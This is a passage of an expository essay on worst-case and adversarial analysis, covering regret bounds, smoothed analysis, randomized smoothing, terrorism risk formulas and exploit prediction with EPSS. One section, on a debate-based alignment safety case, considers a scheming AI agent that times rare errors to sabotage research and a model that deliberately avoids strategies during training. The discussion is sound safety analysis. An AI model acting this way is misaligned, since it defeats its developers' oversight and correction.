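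But a forecaster can reach the target without giving any useful information. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that ignores the data and gives the widest possible range 90% of the time and a zero-width range otherwise. An adversary can force similar behaviour on the adaptive method by always choosing a value just outside any finite range. After 12 misses $\alpha_t$ is below zero, and the method soon settles into a repeating cycle of nine infinite ranges and one miss. It is then right exactly 90% of the time, but every correct range it gives is infinite.

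Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, proves that a forecaster cannot always avoid using wider ranges than necessary. Suppose the forecaster must cover half of all values. In the first half of the period, the values lie between 0 and 0.001. In the second half, they either spread out between 0 and 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.000001, and the forecaster cannot tell in advance which will happen. If the values are going to shrink, the forecaster should wait, because a range a thousand times narrower would cover the whole second half. If they are going to spread out, the forecaster should cover the early values, because covering the late ones takes much wider ranges. In at least one of the two cases, the forecaster's ranges are on average at least 125 times as wide as the best fixed range.

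Exchangeable data do not have this problem. Srinivas also gives a method for arbitrary sequences that keeps its ranges to, for example, at most five times the width of the best fixed range, but they may miss several times more often than the target rate. In the problem with 100 forecasters, by contrast, the learner does almost as well against an adversary as on random data.

Low regret doesn't guarantee the right miss rate. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses a forecaster whose ranges are always slightly too wide, by an amount that shrinks over time. Under a loss that penalizes both misses and unnecessary width, its average regret tends to zero, but it never misses, even though its target miss rate is 10%. The paper proves that controlling a stricter kind of regret does ensure the right rate.

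### Bad experts and opponents who react

A learner with no regret can still fail every time. If an attacker finds e-mails that all 100 spam filters let through, a learner that chooses among the filters lets them through too, and its regret is zero.

Regret also compares the learner with a fixed rule on the same inputs, although an opponent might have responded differently to that rule. Suppose criminals repeatedly attack a company's computers and demand a ransom, and they attack harder if the company paid last time. The table gives the cost of each attack in thousands of dollars.

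| Company's last response | Cost if it pays now | Cost if it refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 8 | 9 |
| Refused | 1 | 2 |

A company that always pays loses 8 per attack, when it would have lost only 2 per attack if it had always refused. Its regret is still zero, which makes paying look like the right policy, because refusing would have cost 9 in each of the same attacks. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) describes such a learner as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

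The paper proposes *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had from a fixed choice if the opponent had reacted to that choice all along. The company's policy regret is 6 per attack. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural meaning against an opponent who reacts. The bound for Hedge still holds in that case, but the company can no longer use it to judge whether it chose well.

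No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. An opponent with unlimited memory can secretly pick one of two options and, if the learner's first move is that option, punish it in every later round, whatever the learner does. The learner has an even chance of choosing that option first.

If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for more than $m$ rounds and see how the opponent responds once it has adjusted. The 2012 paper shows that this turns ordinary regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ into policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 464 instead of 100. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes the same assumption about memory, which seems reasonable for a stream of opportunistic thieves but much less so for an intelligence agency that keeps files on its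 targets.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Regret bounds add up losses, so they are useful only if later successes can make up for earlier errors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They outline how a company might argue that an AI agent will not sabotage the research it does for its developers. The developers train the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. If this works, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Training continues while the agent is in use to keep its error rate from rising as its tasks change.

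These steps lead only to a low error rate. To conclude that the agent is safe, Buhl and colleagues also need the setting to be *low-stakes*, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost and $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The product $\rho k$ must be small compared with everything at stake. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system is then at most of order

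$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon\,T.$$

Suppose a decision can cost at most $100, retraining happens every ten decisions, and the error rate is 0.1%. Ignoring constants, a million decisions then lose about $1.1 million, or just over $1 each. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the same formula would give about $11 trillion, and the guarantee would offer no protection.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, since a scheming agent might err only where the judges would not notice. They then ask how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. If the errors were independent, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent that can choose when to err could behave perfectly in 999 runs and make 1,000 errors in the next, and its average error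 rate would still be 0.1%.

Frequent retraining is meant to prevent this by keeping the error rate low within each run. The plan also resets the agent's data centre between runs so that errors cannot accumulate. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. One large gap is that nobody knows how to verify that a model isn't deliberately avoiding some strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

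In a high-stakes setting, where a single error may cause a catastrophe, the argument fails even if the error rate is correct. Online training no longer helps, because it corrects errors only after they happen. Buhl and colleagues suggest having the system propose several actions and training it on those proposals before it carries any of them out. They expect this to solve only part of the problem.

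## Smoothed analysis

In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses an input and chance then disturbs it slightly. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed this model to explain why some algorithms are fast in practice even though contrived inputs make them extremely slow. Let $C(x)$ be the cost of running an algorithm on input $x$, such as its running time, and let $g$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The new measure combines the two older ones:

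| Kind of analysis | Cost |
|---|---|
| Worst case | $\max_{x} C(x)$ |
| Average case | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[C(x)\right]$ |
| Smoothed | $\max_{x} \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[C(x+g)\right]$ |

Spielman and Teng scale the noise to the magnitude of the input. As the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the smoothed complexity approaches the worst case. If $\sigma$ is so large that the noise swamps the input, the adversary's choice no longer matters and the smoothed complexity is just an average over random inputs.

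The formulas also describe failures if $C(x)$ is 1 on a failing input and 0 otherwise. Suppose a circular dial has a million positions, all equally likely in ordinary use. The adversary picks a position, and the dial then moves at random to one of the 1,000 positions around it.

| Positions that cause a failure | Worst case | Smoothed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000, evenly spaced | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
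| 1,000 in a row | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

Noise makes isolated failures hard to hit, but it gives no protection against a block of failures as wide as the noise.

### The simplex method

A factory manager wants to know how much of each product to make to maximise profit with limited labour and materials. If profit and resource use are proportional to the amounts made, this is a *linear program*. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the profit until no neighbour is better.

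On real problems, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built distorted cubes on which the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables, and other researchers found similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner. Mathematicians then proved that the method is fast on average for random linear programs. Random programs lack the structure of real ones, however, so these proofs did not explain why the method is fast in practice.

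Spielman and Teng proved that if bell-shaped noise disturbs the numbers in any linear program, a version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps that is polynomial in the program's size and $1/\sigma$. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, give this first bound as $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$, ignoring constants. After two decades of improvements by others, they lowered it to

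$$\sigma^{-1/2}\,d^{11/4}\,(\log n)^{7/4}.$$

Halving the noise multiplies the first bound by about a billion and the new bound by 1.4. For 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and $\sigma = 0.0001$, the first bound is $10^{488}$ steps and the new bound is about a billion, which is still far more than users see in practice.

Bach and Huiberts also prove that some linear programs still require about $\sigma^{-1/2}$ steps after noise is added, whichever route the algorithm takes from corner to corner. No simplex method can therefore depend much less on the noise, although these programs are enormous, with about $10^{26}$ constraints for ten variables and $\sigma = 0.01$. Much of the improvement in the upper bound came from having the algorithm choose a random direction, which lets the proof rely less on noise in the data.

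### Whether real problems contain the noise

Spielman and Teng expected their result to apply in practice because most real data are noisy. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black and colleagues accept the theorems but dispute this explanation, because real linear programs do not look like noisy ones.

In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraint matrix are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. Spielman and Teng suggested adding noise only to the entries that are already non-zero, but Bach and colleagues point out that, with one standard rule for choosing the next corner, the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on a Klee–Minty cube perturbed this way.

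The theory also gives better guarantees when the data are noisier, but software manuals tell users to enter numbers as precisely as possible because rounding can slow the method down. Real entries may depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys. In the test problem PILOT4, one constraint has coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819, which look like imprecise measurements. Changing them independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by an average of 150% of the required amount.

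I think these objections are decisive against the claim that noise in the data explains the method's speed. Bach and colleagues offer an explanation based on how programmers write simplex software, which tolerates tiny violations of the constraints, expects sensibly scaled numbers and may slightly perturb the limits at random. They prove that the expected running time is polynomial under such assumptions. The random noise here comes from the software, so the user's data need not be noisy.

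### Smooth adversaries

More recent work leaves out the noise and limits the adversary's distribution directly. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution $Q$ *$\sigma$-smooth* if, for every set $A$ of inputs,

$$Q(A) \le \frac{D(A)}{\sigma}.$$

They take $D$ to be the uniform distribution, but the definition works for any fixed base distribution. Here $1/\sigma$ is the highest density ratio the adversary may use, whereas earlier $\sigma$ was the size of the noise. At $\sigma = 1$ the adversary must use $D$, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 it can come closer to picking a single input. On the dial, $\sigma$ is 0.001.

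Taking $A$ to be the failure set gives

$$Q(F) \le \frac{p}{\sigma}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $\sigma = 0.01$, each input causes a failure with probability at most $p/\sigma$, or one in 10,000. An adaptive adversary may choose a new distribution after every response, but each must be smooth, so a thousand inputs cause at most 0.1 failures on average. Feedback and replay cannot raise this limit because the adversary cannot choose inputs exactly, unlike the thief at the clicking lock, who had to set the dials exactly to use what he heard.

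The limit on the density ratio becomes useless when inputs consist of many numbers. Suppose the adversary can only confine each number to half of its range, and the number is then chosen at random within that half. The density ratio is 2 for one number, about a million for 20 numbers, and a figure with more than 45,000 digits for the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture. Block and Polyanskiy warn that in high dimensions a limit on the density ratio may be too large to be meaningful.

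### Why thresholds become learnable again

In the problem of the machine part that fails above an unknown temperature, an unrestricted adversary wins every round by asking about the middle of the remaining gap. A smooth adversary with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a uniform base distribution from 0 to 100 degrees must spread each question over at least 10 degrees in total. Once the gap is narrow, most questions therefore fall outside it, where the learner already knows the answer.

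Let the learner predict a failure in the upper half of the gap and survival in the lower half. Each error then at least halves the gap. After $k$ errors the gap is at most $100/2^k$ degrees wide, and a question lands in it with probability at most $10/2^k$. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of errors is therefore at most

$$k + 10{,}000\cdot\frac{10}{2^k}$$

for any $k$. At $k = 16$ this is less than 18. Even with $\sigma$ at one in a million, the same argument gives fewer than 35 errors.

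Haghtalab and colleagues proved a general result for any class of rules with VC dimension $d$, including cases where no rule is perfect. Against an adaptive smooth adversary, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most about

$$\sqrt{Td\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}} + d\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma},$$

and they proved a nearly matching lower bound. A finite VC dimension is enough, as it is for independent data, and the Littlestone dimension no longer matters.

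Their learner runs the Hedge algorithm on a finite list of rules. Every rule in the class has a stand-in on the list that gives the same answer on nearly all inputs from the base distribution. An adaptive adversary might steer its questions towards inputs on which the best rule and its stand-in disagree. To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues use a *coupling*, a way of generating two random sequences together so that one can be compared with the other. In the simplest case, the adversary picks a set $S$ with base probability at least $\sigma$, and chance picks an input from $S$. The coupling produces that input as follows:

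1. Draw $k$ inputs from the base distribution.
2. If any of them lie in $S$, pick one of those at random.
3. If none do, draw a new input directly from $S$.

The resulting input has exactly the distribution the adversary wanted. It is also one of the $k$ ordinary draws, unless all of them missed $S$, which happens with probability at most $(1-\sigma)^k$. Over $T$ rounds, the probability that this happens at least once is at most $T(1-\sigma)^k$, which is about 0.04% for $\sigma = 0.01$, 10,000 rounds and 1,700 draws per round. The adversary's 10,000 inputs therefore almost always lie in a pool of 17 million independent ordinary draws. The argument extends to every smooth distribution because each one is a mixture of uniform distributions on sets like $S$.

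Adding inputs to a sample never reduces the number on which two rules disagree, so the adversary's inputs contain at most as many disagreements as the whole pool. Standard theorems about random samples bound the number in the pool for all the rules at once. For a single failure set known in advance, the bound $p/\sigma$ is simpler and tighter.

### Weaker limits on the adversary

Haghtalab and colleagues' learner needs to know the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) shows that without this knowledge, the best possible regret for some classes is about $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$, even if one rule in the class makes no errors. For $d = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 errors at $\sigma = 0.01$. At $\sigma = 0.0001$ it is 10,000, or one per round, so the bound guarantees nothing.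 The formula for a known base distribution gives about 390 and 450. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) proves that not knowing the base distribution also makes it harder to predict probabilities.

The adversary is stronger if only its KL divergence from the base distribution is limited, say to $\kappa$. It can then ask a small share $\varepsilon$ of its questions at density ratios above roughly $e^{\kappa/\varepsilon}$. A learner can accept errors on all of those, at a cost of $\varepsilon T$, and treat the rest as coming from a smooth adversary, at a cost of about $\sqrt{Td\kappa/\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance the two costs gives the regret that Block and Polyanskiy prove, apart from logarithmic factors:

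$$T^{2/3}(d\kappa)^{1/3}.$$

With $\kappa = 2$, $d = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this is about 580, compared with about 350 if no density ratio exceeds 7.4. Block and Polyanskiy leave open whether a better learner exists.

Some limits on the adversary are too weak to make learning possible. If the adversary may change the probability of any event by up to ten percentage points, it can choose the worst possible input in a tenth of all rounds, forever, and thresholds become unlearnable again. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, show that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning if the adversary's chance of choosing an input from a set must shrink to zero as the set's base probability does. A KL limit satisfies this condition. They also show that for thresholds and other linear rules, a single learner succeeds under every limit that permits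 learning, without needing the limit as an input.

### Randomized smoothing

A defender who cannot rely on noise in the world can add some, as in randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat", when the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $p_A$ is above one half, the answer remains "cat" for every image within a Euclidean distance of

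$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, this is $0.5 \times 2.33$, or 1.16.

When an adversary changes the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with the same $p_A$, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. Its probability of answering "cat" falls to

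$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

If the classifier's decision boundary is flat, moving the input by 1 lowers the top class's probability under noise from 99% to 63%, and moving it by 1.16 lowers the probability to 50%. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well. Since the boundary could be flat, nobody can certify a larger distance from $p_A$ alone.

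The noise is far larger than the change it protects against. For an ImageNet picture, the noise has a total length of about 194, but it is spread over 150,528 directions, so it typically moves the picture by only 0.5 in the adversary's direction. A certified distance of 1 covers turning one pixel value from black to white, or changing each of 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255.

All this noise makes the images harder to recognize. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report these results for a strong classifier that first removes as much of the noise as it can:

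| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct, unaltered images | Certified correct to distance 1 | Certified correct to distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 56.0% | 37.4% | 24.0% |

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports 88.6% accuracy for the same type of classifier without noise. The table contains a zero because the test used 10,000 noisy copies per image. With that many samples, even a unanimous vote shows only that $p_A$ is at least about 99.93%, which limits the certified distance to about $3.2\sigma$, or 1.6.

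Sun and colleagues let a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each image. This kept accuracy on unaltered images at 74.0% while certifying 17.0% of images to distance 2. On small CIFAR-10 images, their method took 23 seconds per certificate, and the standard method took 14.

Smoothing now reduces accuracy less than it did. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the 2019 classifier was correct on 57% of unaltered images and certifiably correct on 37% for any change up to distance 1. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, raised these figures to 79% and 64% by training the classifier on badly denoised images. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% could easily be off by nine points.

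### Who supplies the noise

Every guarantee from smoothing requires someone other than the adversary to add the noise after the adversary's last choice. Randomized smoothing meets this condition if the defender draws new noise for each image. If the defender reused the same 10,000 noise samples, an adversary who knew them could search for an image on which they gave a misleading vote. Even with new noise, each certificate in these tests may be wrong with probability up to 0.1%, so an adversary who submits 10,000 images could get up to ten false certificates on average.

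For a sticker on a road sign, the condition is plausible. The attacker chooses the sticker but not the exact image, because the car's distance and angle, the light and the vibration of the camera all vary. A pattern that works from only one position will rarely work on the road. But attackers can design patterns that work from many positions, like the stickers in the 2018 stop-sign experiment. These patterns correspond to the block of 1,000 failures on the dial.

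A moving camera also does not make the attacker smooth relative to ordinary driving. If ordinary roads have no such stickers, the density ratio is infinite however much the camera shakes, and a failure probability measured on those roads does not bound the failure probability under attack. Testers would need to measure failures on signs with a range of stickers wide enough to include the attacker's.

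Attackers can sometimes choose among inputs after noise has been added. For example, someone might photograph a forged document 1,000 times and upload only the photograph most likely to fool an automatic check. If each photograph comes from a $\sigma$-smooth distribution, choosing among $N$ of them raises the limit on the density ratio from $1/\sigma$ to $N/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the limit rises from 100 to 100,000.

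Smoothed analysis assumes that random noise alters an input after the adversary chooses it, but a language model receives exactly the characters an attacker typed. The attacker can proofread the prompt to remove accidental typing mistakes, and the model's random choice of words adds noise only to the answer. Developers could change some characters at random before the model reads a prompt. By analogy with images, the resulting guarantee would cover prompts that differ by a few characters from one the model handles safely, but an attacker can write an entirely different prompt.

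## Whether a deliberate attack has a probability

Governments that divide a security budget among ports, power stations and stadiums want to know how likely an attack on each one is. According to Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, several US methods for setting these priorities use the formula

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}.$$

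Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. Suppose a port has a 1% chance of an attack this year, half of such attacks would succeed, and a success would cost $1 billion. Multiplying the three gives a risk of $5 million a year.

Critics accept the arithmetic, since the formula just calculates an expected loss. They object to how analysts estimate the probabilities and how governments use the result.

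### Forecasts that change the attack

The main argument against the formula has three premises:

1. Attackers can learn something about the defences, by watching them or by reading published assessments.
2. They attack wherever they expect to do best.
3. Defenders use the estimated probabilities to decide where to put their defences.

If all three hold, the probability of an attack on a target depends on the estimate and on what the defender does with it. An attacker can switch targets when the first one is reinforced, whereas reinforcing a city's buildings does not change where earthquakes occur.

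Suppose a company has one guard and keeps $10 million of goods in a northern warehouse and $8 million in a southern one. A thief is certain to succeed at an unguarded warehouse and has a 50% chance at a guarded one. The thief goes wherever the expected haul is larger.

| Where the guard is | Expected haul, north | Expected haul, south | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $10 million | $8 million | $10 million |
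| North | $5 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| South | $10 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| North on two nights in three, at random | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |

Suppose a company has one guard for two warehouses, and an analyst correctly predicts a theft at the northern one. The company sends the guard there, expecting to cut its loss to $5 million, but the thief takes $8 million from the southern one instead. If the analyst then predicts a theft in the south and the guard moves there, the thief goes north. Each forecast was right until the company acted on it. If the thief cannot see where the guard is that night, the company does best by dividing the guard's time so that the thief can expect to take the same amount from either warehouse.

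Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe a terrorist who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks, from most to least likely, and picks the third. He does so because the defender may be ready for the first two and the last two may be too hard. Another terrorist, who has no idea what will work, picks whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The defender's forecast then comes true, but it would also have come true if the ranking had been random.

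Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker only wants to succeed, and may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan would work. Their figures imply these results:

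| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out cannot settle on one probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means defending both. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% in the first case to 72% in the last, because an informed attacker makes fewer attempts but wastes none of them. Brown and Cox therefore seem wrong to call the last case the least risky on the grounds that it is the only one in which the attacker may give up.

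Records of past attacks can mislead the defender too, as another of their invented examples shows:

| Attackers | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works nearly twice as often as plan A for both groups, and A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the totals would strengthen the defences against A, but pushing attackers from A to B would make them more successful.

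The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) raised similar concerns about the first US assessment of bioterrorism risk, completed in 2006. It criticized the assessment for not modeling terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and also found statistical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support.

### Probabilities as summaries of belief

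In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks. They regard expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. In their view, every probability depends on what the assessor knows, whether the event is a terrorist attack or a pump failure. A 10% chance of attack summarizes an analyst's belief so that officials can compare ways of spending money, and it does not imply that terrorists act at random.

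Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show that the critics' methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know. They also point out that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice.

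Beliefs about attackers can survive the warehouse example if analysts estimate a separate probability for each possible defence $d$:

$$\text{Risk}(d) = \Pr(\text{attack} \mid d)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}, d)\,C(d).$$

The probability of a theft in the north is 0 if the guard is there and 1 if the guard is in the south. An analyst who adds up the risks at both warehouses for each plan will find the best one. Cox's alternative is similar. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes him recommending that defenders predict the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. Game models of attackers develop this idea. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a framework for breaking down risk, but it calls risk a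 function of the three, which need not be their product.

This answers the logical objection, but the analyst still needs a source for the probabilities. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting international crises. A naive model based on recent events came close to the system's 80% accuracy target but missed every new outbreak of conflict.

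The argument against assigning probabilities to attacks is much weaker when attackers don't respond to defences, as when criminals run a downloaded program against every address on the internet. If many people behave like this, their total activity may be regular enough to forecast.

### Predicting which software flaws attackers will use

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the best evidence that such forecasts can work. It estimates, for every published software flaw, the probability that someone will be seen exploiting it within the next 30 days. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 12,087 new flaws recorded in the first three weeks of November 2026, so companies need a way to choose which to fix first.

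*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Its 1,477 inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's type and age, words in the flaw's description, public attack code and mentions on Twitter. The developers trained a model to predict attacks recorded by several organizations' sensor networks. Over six and a half years, these networks recorded attacks using 6.4% of all published flaws.

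The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and rates more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* shows the practical benefit more clearly. A common rule is to fix every flaw that scores at least 7 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Following this rule meant fixing 50.7% of all flaws to cover 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next 30 days. With EPSS, a company could get about the same coverage by fixing 6% of all flaws.

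Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, gave the fourth version a harder test. They used EPSS and CVSS scores from 30 days after publication to make two separate selections, each containing 5% of recently published flaws. They then counted how many flaws in each selection were added in the next 180 days to the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Of the 40 listed flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection 5, where random choice would average 2. For early 2026, the counts were 3 and 4 out of 11, though the CVSS count could have been anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on how the researchers chose among flaws with equal severity.

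These results are worse than the developers' partly because the tasks differ. The developers count about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, including old ones, while Martinuz and Ceravolo count only new additions to a much shorter list. EPSS is clearly better than chance at both tasks. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) advises against using EPSS alone, because its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. The paper recommends treating every flaw on a list like CISA's as certain to be exploited.

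Attackers might try to manipulate EPSS scores by drawing attention to harmless flaws. The third version of EPSS counted Twitter posts without filtering out bots. Ido Ikar of the security firm Morphisec showed in 2024 that artificial activity could raise a score. The flaw he chose rose only from the 41st to the 51st percentile, CISO2CISO reports, which would hardly change its priority for repair. FIRST, which publishes EPSS, keeps the model and its data private, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). This makes manipulation harder to plan, but anyone can check the daily scores to see whether it worked.

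An attacker can more simply use a flaw quietly and keep the attack code private. The sensors mostly recognize known attack patterns, so they may miss such an attack, and the model's measured accuracy excludes undetected attacks. Some attacks also come too early for any forecast. VulnCheck found that 23% of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026 had been exploited on or before the day they were published.

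If companies always fixed the flaws with the highest scores, attackers would have a reason to use others. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues, 2017) argues that forecasts would still help, because attackers would have to settle for less attractive flaws. This is a good argument if the attackers' second choices are much worse, but the thief's second choice, the southern warehouse, was nearly as good as the first.

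EPSS forecasts what a crowd of attackers will do somewhere in the world, not whether a particular company will be attacked. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never turn up in more than 0.02% of organizations. EPSS shows that deliberate attacks can have useful probabilities, but it gives little help to someone guarding a port, because nobody has thousands of examples a month of terrorist attacks on ports.

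### Measuring effort

Security engineers can avoid some of this forecasting by measuring how hard a system is to attack, as Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). Reliability engineers measure the time until a machine fails, but a badly protected computer can run safely for years if nobody attacks it. The proposal replaces time with the effort attackers spend before a breach and treats that effort as uncertain.

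Suppose a breach takes an average of 40 hours of skilled work, and each further hour has the same chance of success. After $h$ hours, the probability of a breach is

$$1-e^{-h/40}.$$

The probability of a breach is 22% if attackers spend ten hours on the system this year and 92% if they spend 100. Engineers can estimate the 40-hour figure by hiring people to attack the system, without knowing how many real attackers there will be. The owner still has to forecast $h$ to get a yearly risk. Someone also has to decide how to combine time, money, skill and inside knowledge into one measure of effort. Once an attacker publishes a working method, the next breach may take minutes.

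The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, uses points to rate the effort an attack requires, which it calls *attack potential*. The table applies the standard's usual scale to a hypothetical sticker that hides stop signs from one model of car.

| Factor | Range of points | Developing the sticker | Copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | 4 | 0 |
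| Expertise | 0 (none) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built types) | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1** |

Fifteen points count as moderate attack potential, so a product whose easiest attack scores 15 resists only attackers below the moderate level. ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, offers a similar scale for *attack feasibility*. On that scale, developing the sticker has medium feasibility and copying it has high. The manufacturer combines this rating with the severity of the possible harm to get a risk level from 1 to 5.

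The points make assessors consider the same factors and show where they disagree. The weights are still conventions, and assessors can score only the attacks they think of. Feasibility also leaves out motive. Trapping a robotaxi with traffic cones would score almost no points, but assessors can't tell from the score whether nobody will do it or one person will do it 30 times.

Nuclear regulators instead set a fixed standard called a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, training and help from insiders. The operator has to show that its guards and barriers would stop them, however unlikely such an attack may be. In the United States, inspectors test this with mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. The standard doesn't predict which plant someone will attack, so acting on it cannot make it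 false.

Officials still have to decide how strong an attack to plan for. US rules do not require plant owners to defend against an attack by a foreign state, for example. Regulators keep the exact limits secret, since attackers who knew them could bring one more person or a heavier weapon. A government that requires defences against ten attackers but not 100 has judged the larger attack too unlikely to justify the cost, even if nobody has written down a probability.

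## Probability distributions over types of attacker

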